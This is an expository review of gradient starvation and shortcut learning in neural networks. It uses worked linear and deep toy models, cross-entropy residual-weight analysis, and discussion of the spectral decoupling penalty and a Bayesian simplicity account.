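# Gradient starvation: how features learned early can block others, and whether a Bayesian preference for simplicity explains the same thing

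## Features, cross-entropy and the ways an early feature can stay dominant

When several properties of the training examples would each be enough to predict the label, a neural network often relies on one and makes little use of the others. Gradient starvation is the proposed explanation that the first property the network learns is already enough to get the training examples right, which leaves little signal for learning the rest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term for cases where the most frequent features of a dataset hinder the learning of rarer but equally informative ones. A rival Bayesian explanation holds that, among all the networks that fit the data, far more rely on something simple, so training tends to find one of those whatever path it takes.

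Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on drawings of simple objects on a black background. Each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these properties was enough to identify the class perfectly. The researchers then tested the networks on objects that broke the pattern, for instance with the colour of class three and the shape of class two, to see which property decided the answer. A plain feedforward network, a 20-layer residual network (a standard image architecture) and a vision transformer all classified the objects by colour, with accuracy near 100% when colour counted as the right answer. When shape counted as the right answer, the feedforward network and the transformer scored 33%, which is chance with three classes. Results varied little across ten runs with different random starting weights.

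The networks could use shape. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to do so on all combinations of the properties, with shape as the label, and such a network also fits the original pictures perfectly. So at least two kinds of solution fit the training data equally well, but ordinary training keeps producing the same kind.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern with texture in place of colour in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They trained small networks to identify which of four shapes an image showed, when texture also strongly predicted the answer. A convolutional network scored 89% on new images that kept the link between texture and shape, and 5.6% on images where the two indicated different classes. A transformer-like network scored 100% and 3.8%. Guessing would have given about 25%; the networks did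 worse because they mostly answered with the texture.

### Which features win

A *feature* here is a property of the input that a network can use to predict the label. The *core feature* is the one that defines the task, and a *shortcut feature* is one that the network learns quickly but that may fail on new data. Which feature counts as core depends on what people want the network to do. For example, nothing in the training pictures used by Scimeca and colleagues marks shape as the core feature and colour as the shortcut.

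A network can rely on a less predictive feature when that feature is easier to extract from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how well it predicts the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. In the paper's artificial data, the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times larger in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more strongly. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that networks favored the easier feature even with a larger gap in predictivity. They relied mainly on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time, although a difficult feature, which required combining several input bits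 in a nonlinear way, was right 90% of the time.

How easily a network learns a feature such as colour depends on the dataset. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) varied how many pixels carried each feature. An 18-layer residual network favoured the features that covered the most pixels, and swapping the large and small features reversed its order of preference. When the signals were equally strong, the network showed no preference among colour, shape and texture. Ease also matters relative to competing features. Murali, Puli and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics* that a misleading correlation becomes a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the core feature.

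In some well-known demonstrations, the dominant feature is both easier to learn and more predictive. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one part of the training set and 80% of the other, while random errors in the labels meant that digit shape could predict them at most 75% of the time. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on test data with the colour link reversed. Colour was the better predictor in training, so a network that relies on it needs no special explanation. Dominance is harder to explain when the neglected feature is at least as reliable as the dominant one.

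### The gradient of cross-entropy

For a task with two classes, a network outputs a single number, the *logit* $f(x)$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Write the correct label as $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. The *margin* is the product $m = y f(x)$. It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the network's confidence. The probability that the network gives to the correct label is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of that probability:

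$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Training changes each parameter $\theta$ according to the slope of this loss. By the chain rule, that slope is the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, which is $-1/(1+e^{m})$, times the derivative of the margin with respect to the parameter:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \; y \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The fraction $1/(1+e^{m})$, called the *residual weight* of the example, is the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at margin 0, where the network is undecided, 0.12 at margin 2, and 0.007 at margin 5. A confidently misclassified example, at margin −5, has a residual weight of 0.993, so it contributes to the parameter update at almost full strength.

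The residual weight matters for gradient starvation because it depends only on the margin, whichever feature produced it. If colour alone lifts a picture to margin 5, the picture's contribution to the gradient for parameters that could respond to its shape shrinks about 75-fold compared with margin 0, just as it does for the colour parameters. The same factor appears in the learning equations of Tachet des Combes and colleagues and in LaBonte and Muthukumar's (2026) analysis in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The factor is above zero at every finite margin, so learning slows rather than stops, and whether the network ever learns the shape depends on how long training runs and on what else acts on the parameters.

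At every step, *gradient descent* adds up the gradients of the training examples and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the total loss. Most people use the stochastic version, which estimates the sum from a small random batch of examples.

A dataset is *separable* if some setting of the parameters gives every training example a positive margin. In a linear model, doubling the weights of such a setting doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite setting is best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the *max-margin classifier*, the one whose smallest margin is largest for a given overall size of the weights. This happens from any starting point, so the limiting direction doesn't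 depend on which feature the model learned first. For almost all datasets, however, the distance to this limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only about halves it.

*Weight decay* changes the end point of training by adding a penalty $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the squared size of the parameters, where $\kappa$ sets its strength. The parameters of a linear model now stop growing when the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the data loss, and the residual weights are still above zero at that point.

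The Bayesian account uses the same loss in a different way. A *prior* is a probability distribution over the network's parameters before it has seen any data, for instance the distribution that supplies the random starting weights. Multiply the prior probability of each setting by the probability which that setting gives to the training labels, rescale so that everything sums to one, and the result is the *posterior*. Because cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of a label's probability, this comes to

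$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)},$$

with $L$ the total cross-entropy on the training set. Two settings that fit equally well differ only through the prior. A large family of settings can hold most of the posterior even if no single member stands out. The formula contains no training steps at all, which is why it offers a real alternative to an explanation in terms of gradients.

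### Delay, under-weighting and trapping

*Lock-in* is the lasting dominance of an early-learned feature, and being learned first is not enough to cause it. Park and colleagues trained networks on photographs with an added texture that matched the object class no more often than chance. On photographs whose texture pointed to the wrong class, these networks scored 30.5%. After one further pass through images in which the texture did predict the class, the score fell to 4.7%. The networks had learned to use the object first, but it lost its dominance almost immediately. The residual weight may explain why. A network that is right on less than a third of such photographs probably does not have large margins on them, so plenty of gradient remained for learning the texture. The experiment provides little evidence about the reverse case, in which a network learns an easy feature first and can already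 classify every example with it.

In that reverse case, the important question is what happens to the other feature. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can reach zero training loss by following the arrows. In their view, learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and the problem is that the network never goes on to learn chess. But "never goes on to learn" can describe quite different situations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

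In the mildest case, *delay*, the network still learns the other feature, but later. Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut feature was simpler or agreed with the label more often, but neurons that responded to the core feature eventually emerged. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the network learned the core feature after a lag if there was a large enough share $\varepsilon$ of *contradicting examples*, on which the shortcut feature gives the wrong label. They proved that if $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the input dimension grows, the shortcut feature still dominates after roughly the number of steps the network would need to learn the core feature on its own. The proof doesn't cover longer training, so it gives only a lower limit on the delay.

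With *under-weighting*, more training does not help, because the other feature gets little weight even at the optimum. Suppose a linear model has two features, colour and shape, which both give the label on every example. Colour enters the input at three times the size, so the logit is $3 y w_c + y w_s$, with weights $w_c$ for colour and $w_s$ for shape. Take the average loss with weight decay $\kappa = 0.01$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\kappa w_c = 3r$ and $\kappa w_s = r$, where $r$ is the residual weight, the same for every example. The colour weight is therefore three times the shape weight, and colour contributes nine times as much to the margin. The margin is about 5.25, of which shape supplies 0.52. If colour entered at the same size as shape, shape would supply 1.96. Making colour stronger therefore reduces the weight on shape, even though shape is just as reliable as before.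 Pezeshki and colleagues formally define gradient starvation as a fall of this kind at the optimum.

*Trapping*, the strongest sense, means that a better or more probable solution exists but training never reaches it. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*, give an example with only three data points, where gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps ends at a stationary point and misses the best solution, even in a network with infinitely many neurons. Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe a simpler trap. A ReLU hidden unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so if its input is negative on every example, it receives no gradient and never changes. They identified starting weights from which their small network gets stuck this way and gives both classes a probability of 0.5. Both results prove that training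 can get stuck, but neither involves an easy feature blocking a harder one. They suggest that a shortcut feature could trap training, but don't show that this happens.

### Path, end point or probability

Does the early feature win because of how training moves, because of where it ends, or because simple solutions are more probable?

If training dynamics are responsible, colour dominates because it raises the margins before the model has made any progress on shape. Giving shape a head start, or slowing the learning of colour, should then change the result. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead attribute the problem to the solution that training converges to. They show that the max-margin classifier can itself depend more on the shortcut feature than on a core feature that predicts the label perfectly.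 On their account, a head start for the core feature would eventually be lost, while a loss function that stops rewarding ever larger margins would help.

Scimeca and colleagues favour a probabilistic explanation. They roughly measured the complexity of each property of their pictures by looking for the smallest residual network that could learn it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even a network with 273,000 parameters failed to learn orientation. They argue that randomly drawn parameters tend to produce simple functions, so colour-based solutions should fill much more of the parameter space than shape-based ones. The Bayesian version of this argument uses *free energy* to compare regions of parameter space. A region's free energy is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight.

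They also ran a test that bears on whether the training path matters. They took networks that already classified by shape, shifted the parameters by a random amount, and trained them for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on pictures where each property is enough to determine the label. After small shifts the networks still classified by shape, and after larger ones they moved towards colour. Networks that started out classifying by colour kept doing so even after large shifts. The starting point clearly mattered over 50 epochs, which a posterior that ignores the training path does not explain. But a network close to a shape-based solution already has large margins and hence almost no gradient, so all of these explanations predict that it would stay there for a while. The argument from probability predicts the larger region around the colour solutions, but gradient descent learning colour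 quickly could also produce it. Separating the explanations requires cases where their predictions differ, such as a feature that the network learns first although a simpler solution exists, or a learner that fits the same data by a different route.

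## How a quickly learned feature removes the gradient for the others

On the dynamical view, lock-in begins because the network learns some features faster than others. All the useful features start to grow when training begins, but the fastest one raises the margins, which reduces the residual weight for all of them at once. A slower feature keeps roughly what it had gained by then. How little it had gained depends on the relative strength of the features and the number of layers. Both effects appear in a model small enough to solve by hand.

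### A strong and a weak feature in a linear model

Take again the linear model in which colour enters the input at strength 3 and shape at strength 1, and both give the label on every example. This time there is no weight decay, and both weights start at zero. The margin on every example is $m = 3w_c + w_s$. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights follow

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

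where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The colour weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight and also counts three times as much, so colour always supplies nine tenths of the margin and shape one tenth. The margin itself grows at the rate $10/(1+e^m)$, which gives

$$m + e^{m} = 10t + 1.$$

The model is 99% confident in the correct label when $m = \log 99 \approx 4.6$, at $t \approx 10.3$. Shape contributes 0.46 of that margin, so the model would be only 61% confident on a picture with the shape but no colour. If shape had been the only feature in the data, its weight would have followed $w_s + e^{w_s} = t + 1$, and the model would have reached 90% confidence in the same time. Learning both features together reduces colour's contribution to the margin much less, from 4.5 to 4.1.

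The model still answers correctly at 61% confidence. But when colour points to the wrong class, it contributes −4.1 and shape contributes +0.46, so the model gives the wrong answer with about 97.5% confidence.

The shape weight never stops growing, so in one sense the model just learns shape late. Without colour, shape would reach 90% at $t \approx 10.2$. With colour present, shape alone gives 90% only once the total margin reaches 22, at $t \approx 350$ million. The model also under-weights shape, whose share of the margin stays at one tenth however long training lasts.

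The 3 to 1 ratio between the weights doesn't depend on using cross-entropy. Both equations contain the same residual weight, which cancels when one is divided by the other. Squared error gives the same ratio, because its gradient is proportional to the remaining error. It matters only that the same error signal updates both features' weights and that this signal shrinks toward zero during training.

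### Why a second layer makes it worse

In a network with several layers, a feature's effect on the output is a product of weights. The simplest case has one weight per feature in each of two layers. If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, so the feature's effective weight is a square. Write $w_c = a^2$ and $w_s = b^2$, and $r$ for the residual weight. The chain rule now gives

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = 6\, r\, w_c, \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = 2\, r\, w_s.$$

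Each weight grows in proportion to its own size, like money at compound interest, and colour earns three times the interest rate. It follows that

$$\frac{w_s(t)}{w_s(0)} = \left(\frac{w_c(t)}{w_c(0)}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If both effective weights start at 0.001, the colour weight has grown about 1,530-fold, to 1.53, by the time the model reaches 99% confidence. The shape weight has grown by the cube root of that factor, 11.5-fold, to 0.0115. Shape alone then gives a confidence of 50.3%, barely above chance.

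While both weights are tiny, the margin is close to zero and the residual weight is close to one half, so there is no starvation yet, but colour compounds faster than shape. By the time colour is large enough to affect the margin, it is far ahead, and it classifies the examples before shape has moved much from its starting value. When the gradient fades, shape has come less than a hundredth as far as colour, compared with a third as far in the linear model.

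Shape lags partly because it is slow to learn. The two-layer model takes about 7.1 units of time to reach 99%, and shape trained alone would have reached only 68% by then. Trained alone, though, it would still have reached 99% by $t \approx 22$. With colour present, shape can reach even 90% only after the colour weight has grown to about ten million. That would take a training time with almost 14 million digits, so in practice the delay is permanent.

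With a third layer, the squares become cubes, and by the same calculation the shape weight can never exceed 3.4 times its starting value, however large the colour weight becomes. This is extreme under-weighting, not trapping, because parameters that use colour alone are also the smallest that produce a given margin.

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analysed models of this type at any depth $N$, writing each weight as $w^N$ and using squared error. All weights approached their targets at the same rate at depth one, but in deeper models the weights with larger targets reached them first. A two-layer model needed exponentially small starting weights for one weight to nearly reach its target before the next had moved much, while moderately small ones were enough with three or more layers. This supports only the compounding half of the argument, because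 each weight in their model has its own target and its own error. Learning a large weight therefore doesn't reduce the gradient for a small one, and the model eventually learns them all.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived a similar equation for a classifier trained with cross-entropy. With $N$ layers of weights and an input of size $\lVert x\rVert$, the logit $u$ for the positive class grows at a rate proportional to $\lVert x\rVert^{2/N}\, u^{2-2/N}/(1+e^{u})$. As $N$ increases, the exponent on $\lVert x\rVert$ falls and the exponent on $u$ rises, so input size has a weaker direct effect and already having a larger $u$ gives a greater advantage.

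The starting weights matter in classification too. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) studied networks of this kind on separable data, with an exponential loss that behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. Networks with large starting weights behaved like linear models, which spread weight over several features. Small starting weights or extremely long training led to sparse solutions, which concentrate weight on a few features. Some of these limits appeared only once the loss had fallen far below $10^{-100}$, and at realistic settings the simulated networks ended up between the two extremes. Starting weights also matter in the colour-and-shape example, where raising them from 0.001 to 0.1 increases the confidence based on shape alone from 50.3% to 56%. The near-total suppression therefore depends on small starting weights as well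 as on depth.

### Frequent and rare features: the 2018 result

Tachet des Combes and colleagues discovered the effect in features that differ in frequency. In their model, every example of one class contains feature 1, a fraction $q$ of them also contains feature 2, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Each feature is therefore a certain sign of the class wherever it appears. A hidden ReLU unit responds to the two features with strengths $a$ and $b$, and an output weight $z$ multiplies the sum. For features of equal, unit size, the strengths grow as

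$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-q)\,\frac{z}{1+e^{za}} + q\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z(a+b)}}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = q\,\frac{z}{1+e^{z(a+b)}}.$$

Feature 1 gains from every example in the class, while feature 2 gains only from the examples that contain both features, which have the largest margins and hence the smallest residual weights. As long as $b$ is positive, it therefore grows at most $q$ times as fast as $a$. If feature 2 has no head start, $b$ stays below $qa$ throughout training.

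Now suppose that training stops as soon as the network gives every example in the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. The examples with feature 1 alone are the last to get there, when $za = \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. For an input with feature 2 alone, the logit is at most $q$ times that, so the network's confidence is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{q}}.$$

For a feature found in a tenth of the examples, the cap is 61% if training stops at 99% confidence and 72% if it stops at 99.99%. The corresponding caps are 91% and 99% for a feature found in half of the examples, and 51% and 52% for a feature found in a hundredth of them. The 61% matches the linear example because the slower feature also supplied a tenth of the logit there.

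A rare feature would be slow to learn even without a competitor, but rarity explains only part of the cap. With $z$ held at 1, a feature present in a tenth of the examples would reach about 90% on its own in the time the common feature takes to reach 99%. Competition lowers that to 61% or less.

The paper concludes that the network cannot classify an input with only the rare feature, which is more than the theorem proves. A network with 72% confidence in the correct class still classifies the input correctly. The cap on confidence also rises slowly as training continues. For $q = 0.1$, it passes 90% only once the network, given only the common feature, assigns the wrong class a probability below one in 3.5 billion. The result describes how well the network has learned the rare feature by the time training stops.

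The proof also requires favourable conditions. Any two inputs from the same class must point in broadly similar directions, and inputs from different classes must not, which makes the classes separable. At the start, each hidden unit must respond to only one class, its output weight must already have the right sign, and the feature strengths must satisfy $b \le qa$. An appendix drops this last condition by adding a term to the bound, which is small when the starting weights are small. LaBonte and Muthukumar have since removed the need for such a prepared start. In their 2026 analysis, every hidden unit begins with a random direction and a random output sign, and both layers train at once on fresh batches of data.

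To test the idea on real images, Tachet des Combes and colleagues took 12,500 photographs of cats and 12,500 of dogs. They compressed the cat photographs' pixel values into the darker half of the range and the dog photographs' into the brighter half. A network similar to VGG16, a standard image architecture, then scored 100% on both the training images and new images altered in the same way. On unmodified test photographs it scored 43.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

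The network clearly relied on brightness. They attribute this to brightness appearing more often than whiskers and body outlines. But the manipulation changed more than frequency. Brightness affects every pixel, and a network can detect it by adding up the pixels, so scale and ease of extraction could explain the result just as well. The experiment also recorded only the finished network's accuracy, not the gradient for the animals' shapes during training. A Bayesian who thinks that brightness rules fill most of the parameter space would have predicted the same scores.

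### What makes a feature fast

In the theory, frequency and scale affect learning speed in much the same way. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also showed that the time a network needs to reach a given confidence on a class is roughly inversely proportional to the class's share of the data times the size of its inputs, so doubling either one roughly halves the time.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the training set, and the network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. For a linear network whose data fall into clusters, patterns tied to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. So if most landbirds in a dataset stand in front of forest, the network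 learns the forest background quickly.

They then measured how well different labellings of real photographs matched the top eigenvectors in a pretrained 18-layer residual network. The shortcut labelling matched better than the true one on both Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained networks' answers. A second test avoids this problem because they added the shortcut themselves, as a small patch on images of handwritten digits. The match for the patch labelling rose as they enlarged the patch from one pixel to 7 by 7.

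Hermann and colleagues varied the scale of features and how easy they were to extract, while tracking how predictive each feature was. For each example, they generated a core value and a shortcut value and embedded both in a 100-dimensional input. They could multiply either value by a constant, or pass it through a random network of several layers so that recovering it took more computation. Networks were biased towards the value with the larger multiplier, and also relied too heavily on the one that had passed through fewer layers.

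The same held for images. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on pictures of a circle and a square, with one feature encoded in the circle's colour and the other in the square's. When the two features were equally predictive, the network relied more on the circle the larger it was. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle than the square even if the circle was less predictive. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour each made networks more accurate on pictures where the bird and background did not match.

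Linear networks, however, showed almost no such bias. This result differs from the linear example with colour and shape because the data differ. In these experiments, each of the two values is sometimes wrong, so there are always some examples on which only the other can reduce the error. With squared error, which Hermann and colleagues used throughout, a linear model then has a single best solution, and multiplying a feature by ten just makes its best weight a tenth as large. In the worked example, colour and shape always agree, so the data don't fix the ratio of their weights, and the speed of learning decides it.

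A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to bring the bias back. Hermann and colleagues also prove that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the linear version is unbiased, while the ReLU version is always more sensitive to the larger of two equally predictive features. The proof assumes that the examples of a class lie close together and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Even then, the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

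Starvation may explain why nonlinear networks differ from linear ones. A flexible network can memorise the examples that the shortcut gets wrong, which removes the error it would have needed to learn the core feature. But the experiments compared networks only after training, so they show that the networks rely on the shortcut, not that a missing gradient is the cause.

Some evidence suggests that the order of learning itself matters. *Representation biases* (2025) discusses experiments in which networks learned both an easy and a hard feature, but the easy one was more prominent in their internal activity. Making a feature more common in the data had a similar effect to making it easier. Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so something other than order must also favour the easy feature.

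Other researchers have applied the idea more widely, sometimes too loosely. In the equations above, one feature can starve another only if both predict the same label on the same example. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) argues that the coarse content of an image, such as broad areas of light and dark, starves the fine detail, and that networks can learn from the detail once the coarse content is gone. That fits the mechanism, because both kinds of content are present in the same picture. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes gradient starvation in language models, where common, easy words supposedly use up the training effort before the model learns the rare, important ones. This fits less well, because each word to be predicted has its own residual weight. A model that predicts "the" with confidence loses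 the gradient from "the" but not from the rare word that follows. Common words can dominate the early updates because there are so many of them, but once the model predicts them well, cross-entropy shifts the gradient towards the words it still gets wrong.

There is also no agreed measure of how easy a feature is. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several definitions, including ones based on the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the smallest network that can learn the feature, and how well a linear readout can find it before training. Paren's experiments used parities, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. More bits make the feature harder, and random errors make it less predictive. Transformers were less affected by errors than plain feedforward networks, but more affected by additional bits.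 The same feature was clearly not equally easy for both, though the architecture may not be the whole reason, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and a different learning rate.

These experiments also include a neglected feature that was probably not starved. Paren gave networks five easy parities, each right 60% of the time, and a harder one that was always right. Transformers trained on an endless supply of fresh examples often failed to learn the hard one. But the easy parities leave many examples misclassified, so plenty of gradient remained. In shorter runs on fresh data, transformers also failed to learn a single, perfectly predictive parity with no competitor once it had more than ten bits. To show that one feature starves another, an experiment has to show that the network would have learned the second feature without the first.

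## The theory of starvation at the training optimum, and a penalty meant to prevent it

The 2018 bound on a rare feature depends on when training stops. Three of the same researchers, with new colleagues, later studied the end of training in *Gradient Starvation* (NeurIPS 2021). They proved that, with weight decay, making one feature stronger can lower the network's response to another at the optimum. They also proposed a penalty on the logits that removes this effect in their model. In experiments, the penalty has sometimes helped a lot and sometimes done nothing, and the mathematics partly explains the difference.

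### Features in a linearised network

The proof applies to very wide networks, whose parameters barely move from their random starting values during training. The logit on each example is then almost exactly a linear function of the change in the parameters. Write $\theta$ for that change, measure logits from their starting values, and let $\phi_i$ be the gradient of the logit on example $i$ at the start of training. The margin of the example is

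$$m_i = y_i\, \phi_i \cdot \theta.$$

Stacking the vectors $y_i \phi_i$ gives a matrix with one row per example and one column per parameter. The singular value decomposition factorises this matrix as $U S V^{\top}$. The features of the theory are the columns $v_j$ of $V$, which are directions in parameter space. The diagonal entries $s_j$ of $S$ are the strengths of the features, and $U_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in example $i$. The weight is positive if moving the parameters along the feature pushes the example towards its correct label.

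The network's *response* to a feature adds up the margins of all the examples, each multiplied by the weight of the feature in that example:

$$z_j = \sum_i U_{ij}\, m_i = s_j\, v_j \cdot \theta.$$

### One variable per training example

Cross-entropy with weight decay has no closed-form solution, so Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite it with one extra variable per example, a *dual variable* $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. They use the identity

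$$\log(1+e^{-m}) = \max_{0<\alpha<1} \big[ H(\alpha) - \alpha m \big], \qquad H(\alpha) = -\alpha\log\alpha - (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha).$$

The maximum lies at $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{m})$, so at the optimum an example's dual variable equals its residual weight.

For given dual variables, the best parameters under weight decay $\kappa$ are

$$\theta = \frac{1}{\kappa} \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, \phi_i.$$

Each example pulls the parameters in its own direction, in proportion to its residual weight. Substituting this back leaves a problem in the dual variables alone. Gradient ascent on that problem, at learning rate $\eta$, follows

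$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt} = \eta \left( \log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_j K_{ij}\,\alpha_j \right), \qquad K_{ij} = \sum_k U_{ik}\, s_k^2\, U_{jk}.$$

The sum over $j$, divided by $\kappa$, is the margin of example $i$. The right-hand side is therefore zero exactly when each example's residual weight matches its margin.

The numbers $K_{ij}$ measure how much two examples have in common. When $K_{ij}$ is positive, a step that raises the margin of one example also raises the margin of the other. Features are coupled because a strong feature that appears in both examples raises both margins, which shrinks the residual weight of an example from which the network might have learned something else. The coupling vanishes if each feature occurs in only one example or if all the features are equally strong.

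### When a stronger feature lowers the response to another

Feature 1 starves feature 2, in the formal sense, if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

where the star marks the response at the optimum. (The printed definition has the index of the same feature in both places, evidently a slip, since the theorem that follows it has the version above.)

Theorem 2 proves that this happens in the smallest case with any coupling, two examples and two features, with weights

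$$U = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{1-\delta^2} & -\delta \\ \delta & \sqrt{1-\delta^2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Feature 1 belongs mainly to example 1 but appears in example 2 with a small weight $\delta > 0$. Feature 2 belongs mainly to example 2 and counts slightly against the correct label in example 1. The overlap between the examples is $K_{12} = \delta\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,(s_1^2 - s_2^2)$. If feature 1 is already the stronger feature, strengthening it lowers the response to feature 2.

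The reason is easiest to see from the formula for the response, which for small $\delta$ is

$$z_2^* \approx \frac{s_2^2}{\kappa}\,(\alpha_2 - \delta\,\alpha_1).$$

Strengthening feature 1 raises both margins, so both residual weights fall. The fall in $\alpha_2$ starves feature 2 by reducing the gradient from the example in which it matters most. The fall in $\alpha_1$ helps feature 2, because feature 2 is a hindrance in example 1, but this effect is the smaller of the two whenever $s_1 > s_2$.

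The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Pezeshki and colleagues use $\delta = 0.6$ and $s_2 = 2$ in a simulation. With those values and $\kappa = 1$, solving the equations numerically shows that increasing $s_1$ from 2 to 6 raises the response to feature 1 from 1.46 to 3.62 and lowers the response to feature 2 from 0.21 to 0.16, a loss of about a quarter. This is far milder than the near-total suppression in the two-layer example with small starting weights. The proof keeps only the first power of $\delta$ and assumes small residual weights, which requires $\kappa$ to be small compared with the squared strengths. The paper argues, without proof, that the same reasoning extends to many features taken in pairs.

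Theorem 2 is about features being under-weighted at the training optimum, not, despite the name, about gradients running out during training. With weight decay, the loss of a linearised network has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point and whatever the order in which it learns the features. (The minimum is also the peak of the Bayesian posterior if the prior is Gaussian.) The differential equation does include time, but it describes the dual variables climbing towards their optimum, not the parameters during training. An appendix acknowledges that the two paths may differ and that the theory relies only on their common end point. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* likewise notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients diminishing over the iterations. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) later measured this directly.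 In models that had learned a strong shortcut, gradients from the examples the shortcut classified correctly nearly vanished, and the examples that contradicted it supplied roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient.

The theorem also doesn't cover the purest form of the problem that motivated it, which is how a network divides its reliance between two properties that both point to the correct label on every example. The columns of $U$ are orthogonal, meaning that the products of two features' weights sum to zero over the examples, so two such properties can't be separate features in this theory. In the linear model with colour at strength 3 and shape at strength 1, every example has the same row $(3, 1)$, so colour and shape merge into one feature, leaving no second feature to starve.

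### A penalty on the logits

The remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits:

$$L = \sum_i \log(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2,$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the labels are $\pm 1$, the squared logit equals the squared margin, and the sum of squared margins can be rewritten in terms of features:

$$\sum_i m_i^2 = \sum_j s_j^2\,(v_j\cdot\theta)^2.$$

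Weight decay charges the same price for moving the parameters along any feature. The new penalty multiplies that price by $s_j^2$, so it is heaviest on the strongest features. In the derivation, this puts a factor $S^{-2}$ into the formula for the best parameters. The matrix that couples the examples was $U S^2 U^{\top}$, and it now becomes $U S^2 S^{-2} U^{\top}$, which is the identity. What remains is

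$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{dt} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{\alpha_i}{\mu}\right).$$

No example's equation contains another example's variable. Unlike Theorem 2, this result does not require the overlap to be small, and it holds for any number of features. It does require every strength to be above zero, which means the network can adjust each training example's logit independently of the rest.

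The equations are also identical for all examples, so at the optimum every training example has the same margin $m$, which satisfies $\mu m = 1/(1+e^{m})$. For $\mu = 0.01$, the margin is 3.36, which corresponds to 97% confidence. Puli and colleagues argue that the penalty works because it encourages uniform margins, not because it decouples the learning dynamics. Squared error with a target margin of 1 also has equal margins at its optimum. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that networks trained with squared error are more robust because starvation affects them less, but they see no obvious way to choose the target, since not every picture of a cat is equally cat-like.

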